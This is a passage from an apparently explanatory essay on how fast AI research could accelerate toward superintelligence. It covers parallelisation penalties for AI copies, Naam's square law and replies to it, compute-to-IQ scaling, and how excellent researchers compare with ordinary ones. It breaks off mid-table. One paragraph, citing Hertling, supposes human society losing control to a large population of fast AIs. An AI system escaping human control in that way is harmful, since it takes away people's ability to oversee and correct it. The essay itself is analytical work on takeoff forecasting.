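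Forecasters therefore have to guess λ, and some of their guesses are only implicit. Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of imaginary companies treated fifty times the staff as about three times the labour, which implies a λ of 0.28. Forethought roughly estimates that millions of AI researchers might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. If they replace a few thousand people, labour increases a thousandfold and progress becomes three to six times faster, which implies an exponent of only 0.16 to 0.26. This exponent may reflect a shortage of computing as well as crowding, so it could be too low for crowding alone. One AI 2027 author once used a figure that implies 0.48.

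These values give very different answers for Davidson's 100,000-fold increase in staff.

| λ | Gain from doubling the staff | Gain from 100,000 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100,000 times |
| 0.7 (for illustration) | 62% | 3,200 times |
| 0.48 | 39% | 250 times |
| 0.28 | 21% | 25 times |

A research manager might have a sensible opinion about the middle column. The last column assumes that the same rule holds through nearly seventeen doublings. Nobody has experience of the later doublings, because no research organisation has ever had tens of millions of members.

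A low λ also gives laboratories a reason to run fewer copies at higher speed. Davidson noted that the chips for ten million copies at human speed might instead run 100,000 copies at a hundred times human speed. Both produce ten million AI-years in a calendar year. If λ is 0.48 and output rises in proportion to speed, the smaller, faster team gets about eleven times as much done. Its advantage would be smaller if it spent much of its time waiting for experiments.

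### One month of AI 2027

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, did a calculation with the numbers in AI 2027. In October 2027 of that scenario, the leading company has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher thinking at 57 times human speed. In one month they log

330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 = 1.57 million AI-years

Byrnes called these person-years. He remarked that, by the forecast, a team of a hundred top researchers might take tens of thousands of years to reach superintelligence, and he wondered what they would be doing all day. The work forecast for October alone would take such a team almost 16,000 years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he later wrote that he expects a different kind of AI to reach superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work.

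One of the authors of AI 2027 replied that the answer depends on the parallelisation penalty. The 330,000 copies are 3,300 times as many as a hundred researchers. If having 3,300 times as many workers is only as good as having the original hundred work 50 times as fast, then October is worth

50 × 57 ÷ 12 = 237.5 years

of work by a team of a hundred. The author rounded this to 250 years, and added that the team would have only one month's computing for its experiments, however long it had to think.

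The reply doesn't mention λ, but it implies a value of about 0.48, because 3,300^λ = 50 gives λ = ln 50 ÷ ln 3,300. The author was giving an example of what the penalty might be, not reporting a measurement.

With this value of λ, the month is worth 23,750 human work-years instead of 1.57 million, so the conversion rate is about 0.015. But this rate applies only to a human team of a hundred. A larger human team would also suffer from crowding, so it would need more work-years to do the same research.

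| Size of human team | Years needed to match the AI's month | Human work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 240 | 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 78,000 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 260,000 |
| 330,000 | 4.75 | 1.57 million |

Every row describes the same month of AI research. Byrnes's 1.57 million is correct for a human team of 330,000, which would be as crowded as the AI team. He was wrong to divide that total among a hundred people. A hundred people would lose much less labour to crowding, so each would get about 66 times as much done as a member of the larger team.

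So when λ is below 1, the number of human work-years needed for an amount of research depends on how many people share the work. This is a more awkward problem than an uncertain conversion rate, because it would remain even if somebody measured λ exactly.

### How copies differ from colleagues

All of these values of λ come from intuitions about human teams, and AI copies might work together better or worse than people do.

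A human researcher needs twenty years of education and then some months to settle in, while a new copy of an AI model starts with everything the model has learned. In the example of the late software project, five new copies would have halved the remaining time. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody knows how to train another person to match the most remarkable scientists. If one AI turned out to be that good, a laboratory could run more copies of it.

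Communication might be easier too. Yudkowsky discussed a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a team anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and another master advised. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

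The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, so having more players helped. But it still lost, even though by a rough count of synapses it had several thousand times as much brain as Kasparov. Yudkowsky attributed this partly to how little the players could convey to each other, since they could only describe their ideas in words. A player who had analysed a position deeply couldn't copy that state of mind into a hundred teammates, have each examine a different variation, and then combine what they found. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and accepted that this weakens the evidence substantially.

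A laboratory can already do one thing with language models that the chess team could not: take everything an agent has read and written so far, start a hundred copies from that point, and give each a different idea to pursue. Combining the results, which the chess team also could not do, is harder. The copies usually report to each other in text, and every report takes time and computing power to read. If all 330,000 copies in AI 2027 kept in touch with each other, they would form 54 billion pairs, so they would need managers and summaries just as people do. A future AI might avoid some of this. *Foom & Doom 1* mentions the possibility that clones could merge what they have learned by combining the changes to their weights, the numbers that store a network's knowledge.

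Copies tend to make the same mistakes. If one overlooks a promising idea because of something in its training, the others will probably overlook it too, and a vote among them won't reveal the error. The chess team presumably did well because its players noticed different things. Five thousand copies of its best player would have cast no foolish votes, but they might not have found many new moves.

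Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose n researchers each estimate how promising a research idea is, all are equally accurate, and any two of them have errors with correlation c. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. If c is 0.01, the 330,000 copies are worth about 100 independent judges. If c is 0.1 they are worth ten, and adding more copies makes almost no difference.

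The formula applies to shared judgements, such as which idea deserves the next large training run, but not to work where each copy has its own job, such as writing a thousand separate programs. Human researchers' errors are also correlated, because they read the same papers and follow the same fashions. A laboratory could make the copies' errors less correlated by giving copies different instructions or by using models with different training, but it would lose some of the ease of sharing that makes copies attractive.

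Copies therefore probably lose less than people do when they divide up work that is already planned, and may lose more when they have to decide what to work on. If most AI research is planned work, λ could be well above 0.48. Data on human teams can't show whether it is, so a laboratory would have to test it by giving the same project to teams of ten, a hundred and a thousand agents.

### Stating years and team size separately

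Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by giving the number of researchers and the years of work separately instead of multiplying them. In an older online discussion of AI risk, one participant asked how much progress AI systems could make if, within a couple of years, they did the cognitive work of ten scientists collaborating for roughly "1000 serial years". A total of 10,000 human work-years would not show how many scientists worked together or for how long.

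A forecast in this form is also easy to convert, provided that speed counts in full and each copy is as good as one of the scientists:

calendar years = serial years × (team size ÷ copies)^λ ÷ speed

Suppose a laboratory runs a thousand copies at ten times human speed. It can do a job that would take a thousand scientists ten years in one year, whatever λ is, because the two teams are the same size. A job that would take ten scientists a thousand years is the same number of human work-years, 10,000, but it would take the laboratory one year if λ is 1 and almost eleven years if λ is 0.48.

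## Whether intelligence scales nonlinearly with resources

Running more copies of an AI researcher, or running them faster, doesn't make each copy more intelligent. To reach superintelligence, a laboratory must eventually use its computing power and its researchers' time to build a more intelligent AI. How long that takes depends on how much those resources increase the AI's intelligence.

Both sceptics and believers in a fast takeoff call this relation "nonlinear", but they use the word for different claims:

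- A mind twice as intelligent is more than twice as hard to build.
- Intelligence grows as the logarithm of computing power, so each further step of the same size takes several times as much computing as the one before.
- A small increase in resources can buy a large jump in ability.

Sceptics of a fast takeoff usually make the claims about difficulty and logarithms, while people who expect one talk about jumps. The claims don't strictly contradict each other, because the people who make them rarely measure intelligence in the same way.

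### Naam's square law

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argued in 2014 that an AI designing its own successors would soon make little further progress. His argument has four steps:

1. Most interesting problems get harder faster than they get bigger. Chemists have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing, yet the work is still hard. Exact solutions are hopeless for systems with more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, the cost grows as the square of the size of the system.
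2. Designing a mind is probably a problem of this kind. If difficulty grows as the square, a mind of intelligence 2 takes four times as much work as a mind of intelligence 1.
3. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it does twice as much design work as the team did.
4. Twice the work is not enough to double intelligence again, so each AI improves on the last by less.

In the original post, Naam concluded that such an AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that the AI could always match itself by making a copy.

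The 70% comes from an inconsistent choice of units. The square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70% of 2, so Naam must have assumed that a team of intelligence 1 does just enough work to build an AI of intelligence 1. But the team in his example built an AI of intelligence 2, which takes four units of work under the square law. That AI is twice as capable as the team, so it does eight units in the same time, enough to build an AI of intelligence 2.83, the square root of 8.

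| Designer | Designer's intelligence | Units of work | Successor's intelligence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| First AI | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 41% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 11.3 | 3.36 | 19% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 13.5 | 3.67 | 9% |

The gains shrink and intelligence approaches 4, but no successor is worse than its designer. Naam's updated post gives the correct figures, with gains of 40% and then 19%, and an eventual doubling of the first AI's intelligence.

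In a follow-up post, Naam showed a reader's graph of what happens if difficulty grows as other powers of intelligence, where "intelligence" means ability to do AI research. He concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly linearly. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power k, and the human team again builds an AI of intelligence 2, the ceiling on intelligence is 2^(k ÷ (k − 1)).

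| Exponent k | Ceiling, as a multiple of the human team |
|---|---|
| 1 | none (each AI is twice as intelligent as the last) |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

An exponent of 1 corresponds to what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent system can design systems that are more intelligent in the same proportion. Just above 1, the exact value matters a great deal. With an exponent of 1.1, improvement stops only once an AI is about two thousand times as good at AI research as the whole team that built the first one. Gwern made a similar point about Naam's demand for "escape velocity". Neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the idea of a singularity, claimed that intelligence would increase for ever, and the important question is how far above human level it stops.

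The ceiling also depends on the assumption that every AI designs its successor from scratch, in the same time the human team had. Gwern's remark about copying suggests a more natural assumption. A copy already contains all the design work that went into the original, so the AI only has to add to it. If the first AI adds its eight units of work to the team's four, the total of twelve gives a successor with an intelligence of 3.46, and the next three reach 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6. Intelligence then has no ceiling and rises by nearly two units per generation.

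This still isn't a fast takeoff. If the team needed ten years to build the first AI, each generation takes another ten, and reaching an AI ten times as capable as the team would take about fifty years. More detailed models can also give modest results. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, concludes that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

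Gwern's other objection to the ceiling is that Naam keeps the amount of computing fixed. One could equally assume that each doubling of intelligence takes more computing than the last, so that the limit depends on how much more the AI can get. Companies such as Google and Amazon already control millions of processors. If an AI can get thousands of times as much computing as it started with, it can become much more intelligent even if the amount needed rises steeply. The length of the interval would then depend on how quickly somebody supplies the computing.

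### Corporations and slow tests

Naam also argued that superhuman intelligences already exist and have not taken off. Intel, for example, has tens of thousands of employees and probably millions of processor cores, which it uses to design better processors, which it then uses to design the next ones. Yet the time it takes to double performance stayed roughly constant.

The example only partly supports Naam. Better chips gave Intel's engineers faster simulations but didn't make the engineers more intelligent, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would improve the designer as well as the tools. Intel's history does show that a feedback loop can run for decades at a steady pace if the problems get harder as fast as the tools get better.

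Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, accepted Naam's conclusion that a single AI wouldn't improve itself in days or weeks, and added another reason. Suppose the first AI runs on 10,000 computers and has a thousand ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checking that nothing else has got worse. Testing them one at a time would take 1.4 years, and the AI is too big to run many tests at once.

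Hertling did not find this reassuring. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the AI that needed 10,000 computers would need a hundred after ten years and one after twenty. Anyone could then run it, or a single copy could run up to 10,000 times as fast. So even if the square law keeps intelligence from rising much, human society could lose control to a large population of fast AIs that are no smarter than the first.

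### Hard problems and approximate answers

Computer scientists make a more general version of Naam's argument. A critic commenting on the 2012 essay *Why AI may not foom* gave the example of a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, doubling the hardware lets a program handle 1,001 cities instead of 1,000. Many AI problems belong to the same class, so the critic expected more hardware to add little.

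Gwern replied that such results concern exact answers in the worst case, which hardly anyone needs. Programs have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest. Approximation has also worked for protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a problem that had resisted decades of computing. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the equations of quantum mechanics.

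Even a slight advantage at each step can accumulate and decide the outcome. By the ratings Gwern used, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have had a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Gwern also pointed out that chess and Go are extremely hard computationally, but this hasn't kept programs from beating human players.

These are good reasons not to infer limits on AI from complexity theory, but neither they nor Naam's argument shows how hard it is to design a better mind. Naam took his exponent of two from chemistry by analogy, and a slightly different exponent would have given him a very different ceiling.

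### Ten times the computing for each step

There is more evidence about the claim about logarithms, because AI companies have trained models of very different sizes. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, raising spending from $1 million to $10 million adds as much intelligence as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion.

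The history of OpenAI's models fits this description. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, each major generation of GPT took about 70 times as much training compute as the one before. Each was perceptibly better, but in most areas of life people would hope for more from 70 times the resources.

Researchers can describe the trend more exactly by looking at a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. As Beren (2022), in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, explains, loss follows a power law in the amount of data or the number of parameters:

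loss = a × size^(−b)

If b is 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts what remains by 11% again. Equal percentage cuts in loss therefore take ever larger increases in resources. The formula doesn't show how intelligence scales, because nobody has a rule for converting a reduction in loss into an improvement in reasoning.

Yudkowsky described a scenario, which he did not believe in, where logarithmic returns stop a takeoff entirely. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains log(w). If it adds this gain to its work and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)). If w is a million, both natural logarithms are about 13.8 and differ only in the fifth decimal place. In this scenario, which he called an "intelligence fizzle", even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically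 more than one, and life would go on mostly as before.

The scenario applies the logarithm to useful work, while Altman applies it to intelligence. Someone slightly more intelligent may get much more work done.

### IQ points per factor of ten

A 2026 online essay tried to express the logarithmic relation in IQ points. It measured resources in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and compared two kinds of curve.

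As models improve, their success rate on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve, which is symmetrical when effective compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. On most benchmarks, success rises from 10% to 90% over 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the average is about one.

Some designers of IQ tests use the same kind of curve for people. Depending on the question, a person's chance of answering correctly rises from 10% to 90% over 25 to 70 or more IQ points, with an average of about 50. If both curves describe the same thing, ten times the effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points. The source gives 25 to 100 points as a plausible range.

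Exponential growth in computing would then produce only linear growth in IQ. Reaching an IQ of 1,000 would require computing to grow by 18 factors of ten, which would take about two decades at the recent rate. The writer expected an IQ of perhaps 300 to 500 by the early 2030s, unless AI greatly accelerated its own development.

One commenter objected that benchmarks have this shape by design. Nobody publishes a test that models already pass, and designers choose questions that models won't pass too soon, so the curves might look the same however fast AI was improving. This is a serious problem for the exchange rate, which depends on how wide the curves are. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions also has a wider curve than any one of its questions, but the figure for people refers to single questions. Correcting for this would make each factor of ten worth more than 50 points.

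Direct measurements suggest that it is worth less. The TrackingAI project gives models IQ questions that are not available online. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. The essay treats this as a lower bound, because models learn some hard questions early and keep failing some easy ones, which stretches out their progress on the test as a whole.

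Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a similar estimate of about one human standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, per factor of ten. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each improved by about the same amount on programming and mathematics competitions. The error bars are large, but these figures come from comparing models with people on the same tests, so they seem more trustworthy than an exchange rate derived by matching the widths of two curves.

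### What an IQ of 300 would mean

Most IQ tests set the median at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points. On that scale, about one person in a billion would have an IQ of 190, and about one in 80 billion, ten times the number of people alive, would have an IQ of 200. No population is large enough for an IQ of 300 to describe anyone's rank. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* objected in 2012 that IQ is a statistical measure, so we can't say that one person is twice as smart as another, let alone how much smarter a machine is.

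Tests based on the difficulty of questions avoid part of this problem. In principle, they could extend to questions that only AIs can answer, and measure the AIs against each other. The 2026 essay suggests treating IQ like a chess rating, in which differences matter but ratios don't. If a gap of 100 points means that the higher scorer reliably beats the lower one, an IQ of 1,000 is the top of a series of opponents with IQs of 100, 200, 300 and so on, each of whom reliably beats the one before.

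This at least gives high numbers a meaning. But an AI could be several places further along the line in mathematics than in geology, in which case it would have no single IQ. Good data also cover only IQs from about 70 to 145. As one commenter noted, most curves look straight over a short enough stretch, so a good fit within the human range is weak evidence about what happens at an IQ of 300.

If we extend the scale anyway, we can work out how the logarithm affects the interval. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the median professional has an IQ of 100 and the best has 160, a gap of 60 points. Kokotajlo and Lifland define superintelligence as starting about twice that gap above the best human, at 280. *The Scaling Paradox* estimates that each year computing grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 12-fold.

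| IQ points per factor of ten | Growth in effective compute needed for 120 points | Years at 12-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 million times | 7.4 |
| 25 | 63,000 times | 4.4 |
| 50 | 250 times | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16 times | 1.1 |

These figures assume that progress continues at its recent pace, with no speedup from AI researchers, so the logarithm doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. If AI made progress ten times faster, even the time in the first row would fall below a year, though AI can improve algorithms much more easily than it can build chip factories.

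If intelligence grows with the logarithm of effort, the returns may match Naam's square law or be better, though a logarithm sounds worse. Suppose that each additional 50 IQ points takes ten times the effort. If every 15 points double an AI's ability to do research, then doubling that ability takes twice the effort, which is the linear case with no ceiling. If ability doubles only every 30 points, doubling it takes four times the effort, as Naam assumed. The same scaling trend can therefore support either side, depending on how much each IQ point adds to research ability.

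### Chimpanzees and people

The case for large jumps comes mostly from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but only humans have landed on the Moon. If every gain in intelligence required exponentially more hardware, we would expect a much larger difference in brain size.

Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between the species lies in better mental algorithms, since evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. He concluded only that the change didn't also require a hundredfold increase in hardware. This is evidence against models in which hardware must grow exponentially before intelligence can improve.

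He also argued from the growth of brains during human evolution. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking is of little use, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, so he concluded that extra brain tissue must have become more worthwhile as the brain's algorithms improved. Economists call the equivalent effect in energy use the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

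Yudkowsky admitted that the argument doesn't give a number. It also doesn't extend to recent evolution, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and brain size doesn't seem to have been under strong pressure to increase recently. Difficult births may partly explain this. Some people have brains 25% larger than average, and they are not superintelligent.

Comparisons across more species make the returns on neurons look worse, with each extra neuron seeming to add less than the one before. Gwern notes that a mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly without obviously being 284 times as smart, and that a cat has eleven times as many as a mouse but is not as good at catching mice as this would suggest. Humans have 113 times as many as cats. Gwern argues that because humans nevertheless transformed the planet, extra neurons can have enormous consequences despite diminishing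 returns.

Perhaps people reached the Moon mostly because they have language. There are many more people than chimpanzees, and people can pass on what they learn, so knowledge accumulates over centuries. People can also think about things that chimpanzees apparently can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven. If a species gains these abilities only once, we shouldn't expect another jump of the same size from an AI with a bigger brain than ours.

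Yudkowsky took this seriously, especially the part about language, but doubted that humans have already gained everything there is to gain. People share knowledge slowly and in words, whereas AIs might transfer complete skills. Many people fail to learn linear algebra, which suggests that human abstract thought could still improve. He acknowledged that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some gain can happen only once.

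*Why AI may not foom* raises a different objection. Evolution could improve many things together: the speed of neurons, their density, the number of connections, the energy available after the invention of cooking, and the algorithms. If intelligence is something like the product of these factors, modest improvements in each would multiply into a large one. An AI confined to its original hardware can improve only its software, so it might progress more slowly. The essay also questions the size of the jump from chimpanzees to humans, since hunter-gatherers don't build things a thousand times as impressive as what chimpanzees build, and modern inventors rely on a long education.

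If another jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans takes only four times the hardware, a laboratory whose computing grows fourfold a year would have it within a year. Most of the interval would then be spent finding the algorithms. The comparable step in human evolution took about five million years, but evolution works by random mutation, so we can't infer from its timescale how many work-years researchers would need.

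### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both expected AI to pass quickly from ordinary human ability to beyond the greatest genius, because the differences between people seemed tiny next to the difference between people and other animals. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, looked at how long machines had taken to cross the human range in particular skills. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to beating Kasparov. Backgammon programs took about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving through the human range gradually. The quick cases were mostly easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic.

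Grace considered whether general AI might be faster, because brains may make better use of extra hardware than chess programs do. Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, and each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 points to a program's rating. For people, she made a rough estimate:

- Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations.
- The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, so a doubling might add about two standard deviations of intelligence.
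- Two standard deviations of intelligence might be worth about 300 Elo points.

The range of human chess players covers about 2,000 rating points. A program that gains 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware would need 33 to 67 doublings to cross that range, or 50 to 100 years at 18 months per doubling. A program that scaled as well as Grace's hypothetical brain would need fewer than seven doublings, or about ten years. Actual programs took about 40 years, presumably less than the 50 to 100 because their software improved too.

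Grace called the correlations between brain size and intelligence problematic but suggestive. Nobody has a brain twice the normal size, and good childhood nutrition could increase both brain size and intelligence without one causing the other. People also differ in intelligence far more than their brains differ in size, and this puzzle led Beren to compare scaling laws with individual differences. At 50 IQ points per factor of ten, an extra 10% of computing would add only two points. People must therefore differ mostly in other ways, such as how well their brains learn, and a laboratory that found a similar improvement for machines could gain a lot without more chips.

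A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that a grandmaster differs from a beginner in training as well as in talent. Practice may account for most of the forty years, in which case that figure is weak evidence of how long a general AI would take to go from average to outstanding intelligence.

Language models are a better test, because nobody trains them for a single game. At TrackingAI's 15 to 20 points a year, a model would take three or four years to go from an IQ of 100 to 160, and another six to eight to reach 280, if IQ is meaningful that high. That is much faster than progress in chess, but still slow enough for the starting point to matter. A forecaster who starts counting when AI matches the median person has 180 points to cover, 50% more than the 120 points for one who starts when it matches the best professional.

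## Quality: whether a better researcher equals a number of ordinary ones

An AI-year equals a human work-year only if each copy of the AI is as good at research as a person, no matter how many copies a laboratory runs or how fast they work. A forecaster can try to adjust for differences in quality with a multiplier, such as counting one excellent researcher as ten ordinary ones. This assumes that some number of ordinary researchers could do whatever the excellent one does.

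The assumption that a better researcher equals some number of ordinary ones fails if the gap in ability is wide enough. No number of chimpanzees would prove Fermat's last theorem, however long they worked or however fast they thought. Yudkowsky thought that people who merely thought faster would not be superintelligences, and remarked that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons.

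One counterargument, from the theory of computation, is that anyone who can follow simple rules can carry out any computation, including whatever a superintelligence does, given unlimited time and paper. Gwern answers with the example of an ant that has billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. Such an ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but it will never exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Somebody would also have had to teach the ant to use the notebooks.

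It is less clear whether enough ordinary researchers could match an exceptional one. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, so science can often do without any one genius. But in both cases the second discoverer was exceptional too. Better evidence for the multiplier may be that ordinary students now use calculus to solve problems that almost nobody could solve in 1680. Some problems are beyond ordinary researchers only until somebody finds the right tools, though this doesn't show that ordinary researchers could have found those tools themselves.

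### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to compare researchers of different quality is to count how many attempts they need. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has probability p of success, an even chance of at least one success takes n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p) attempts. That is 69 attempts when p is 1%, and about 693,000 when p is one in a million. So if an excellent researcher has an even chance of solving a problem and an ordinary one has a 1% chance, the excellent researcher equals 69 ordinary ones on that problem.

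The attempts have to be independent, because a second researcher who makes the same mistake as the first adds nothing. Somebody must also be able to recognise the successful attempt among the failures. If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every n, so no conversion rate exists.

We can combine this formula with the IQ-test curves, on which the chance of answering a typical question rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 points. In the table, the median professional is again at 100, the best professional is at 160, and superintelligence starts at 280. Each comparison uses questions that the stronger of the two workers has a 50% chance of answering.

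| Stronger worker | Weaker worker | Weaker worker's chance | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 160 | IQ 100 | 1 in 200 | 136 |
| IQ 280 | IQ 160 | 1 in 38,000 | 26,000 |
| IQ 280 | IQ 100 | 1 in 7.4 million | 5.1 million |

Once the gap is large, each further 50 points multiplies the number of attempts by about 81. The result depends heavily on the question. The 136 attempts in the first row would fall to 30 on a question where the rise from 10% to 90% takes 70 points, and would increase to 26,000 on one where it takes 25 points.

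These curves never reach zero, so using them assumes that every conversion rate is finite. They would give chimpanzees a small positive chance of proving Fermat's last theorem. The lower two rows extrapolate far beyond the human data.

### Checking one step at a time

Research usually takes many steps, so the value of a better researcher depends on when mistakes are found. Suppose a project has a hundred steps that all have to be right. A careful researcher gets each step right 99% of the time, and a less careful one 95% of the time. If nobody checks the work until the end, the careful researcher has a 37% chance of success and the less careful one has a 0.6% chance. It would take 77 of the less careful researchers, each attempting the project independently, to have the same chance of at least one success.

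Now suppose that a test catches every mistake immediately, and the researcher repeats the step. The careful researcher needs 101 tries on average to finish the project, and the other needs 105. The careful one is now worth only 1.04 of the other, although neither has changed.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind for language models. At each step, a model proposes several ways to continue, and imperfect critics choose among them. If the chance of a bad choice at each step is at most ε, the chance that the project fails is at most ε times the number of steps. More proposals and more rounds of criticism reduce ε, if the model sometimes proposes a good continuation and the critics do better than chance.

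This helps explain why crowds do well at some scientific problems. Yudkowsky mentioned Foldit, an online project in which volunteers guess how proteins fold. In 2013 it was at the frontier of some prediction and design problems. A computer scores each shape, so players can keep the changes that help and undo the rest. They don't need to know enough chemistry to get the whole structure right at once.

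AI research contains both kinds of work. A programmer can test a piece of code within seconds, so a weaker AI can make up for its mistakes with more tries. But a director who chooses the wrong line of research may not find out for a year.

### Why a few scientists publish so much

A few scientists produce much of the output, as we might expect if exceptional researchers are worth many ordinary ones. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors who had written n papers fell roughly as 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and one with ten. If this rule held exactly and nobody wrote more than a hundred papers, the 6% of authors with at least ten would have written 45% of all papers.

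The top authors can publish dozens of times as much as others without being dozens of times more able. In 1957 William Shockley proposed that publishing a paper depends on about eight factors, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and writing it up adequately. If output is the product of these factors, someone who is 50% better at each publishes 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. A product of many independent factors roughly follows a lognormal distribution, so most people produce little and a few produce a great deal. Gwern calls this a leaky pipeline.

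Output also depends on things other than ability. A scientist who succeeds early gets grants and students, and the students' papers may carry the scientist's name. Some people publish little because they teach or leave for industry. We therefore can't infer from the skewed distribution how much output would rise if a more able researcher replaced an ordinary one in the same job.

In Shockley's model, an AI that matched a person on seven of the eight factors but was only a tenth as good at recognising a worthwhile result would produce a tenth as much. An AI that was 50% better than a person at all eight would produce as much as about 26 people, even though it wasn't exceptional at any one of them.

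Paper counts can't show whether ordinary researchers could replace an exceptional one, because counting already treats every paper as equal in value. For example, 26 routine papers count 26 times as much as the one that introduced special relativity.

### Crowds against chess champions

Chess offers a more direct comparison, since a crowd and a champion can play each other. In Kasparov's 1999 game against the world, the crowd lost even though people on its side had thought of the right moves. Later computer analysis showed that the position after move 50 was a draw. At move 54, three of the crowd's four official advisers recommended moves that would have kept it drawn, but the voters chose the fourth adviser's move, which lost.

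The fourth adviser was Irina Krush, aged 15, whose recommendations the voters had followed from the 10th move to the 50th. She collected the forum's ideas and refutations in one large analysis, with help from strong grandmasters. Organising the work this way made the team much better than a set of independent voters, but it also meant that one mistaken analysis could decide the vote.

A crowd did better in 2025, drawing with the world number one, Magnus Carlsen, in 32 moves over six weeks (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The players cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, so most of the 143,000 can't have voted regularly. On move five, 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and the move the team played won by only 700 votes. According to one of the team's five coaches, the players later became more organised and began checking for moves that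 might lose the game before they voted.

Other crowds have had mixed results. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* notes that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024. Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014 but drew with another in 2002, when he was eleven.

None of these games shows how many ordinary players equal a champion, because the crowds had strong players to suggest and explain moves. They do show how much depends on choosing well. A chess position usually has thirty or forty legal moves, so the crowd can always vote for the best one. If just 24 people each picked at random from 35 moves, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of them picked the best move, but they wouldn't know who had. Most research has no short list of possible ideas, so a crowd may not have the right one to choose from.

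### What more attempts do for a weaker model

Researchers can test the retry formula properly on language models, because they can give a model the same problem many times and erase its memory between attempts. The formula greatly overestimates the model's success if p is its average success rate.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) illustrates why with two models that both have an average score of 50%. Model A solves every problem half the time, while Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With seven attempts at each problem, A would solve over 99% of them, but B would still solve 50%. A few attempts by A can therefore replace one attempt by a much better model, but no number of attempts by B can.

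Real models are somewhere in between. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave 32 attempts at each command-line task to small models with 9 billion parameters and to the much stronger GLM-5.2, and graded each attempt automatically. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software.

| Model and tasks | Solved in one attempt | Formula's prediction for many attempts | Solved in many attempts |
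|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax-9B, easier command-line tasks, 32 attempts | 55.1% | nearly 100% | 84.0% |
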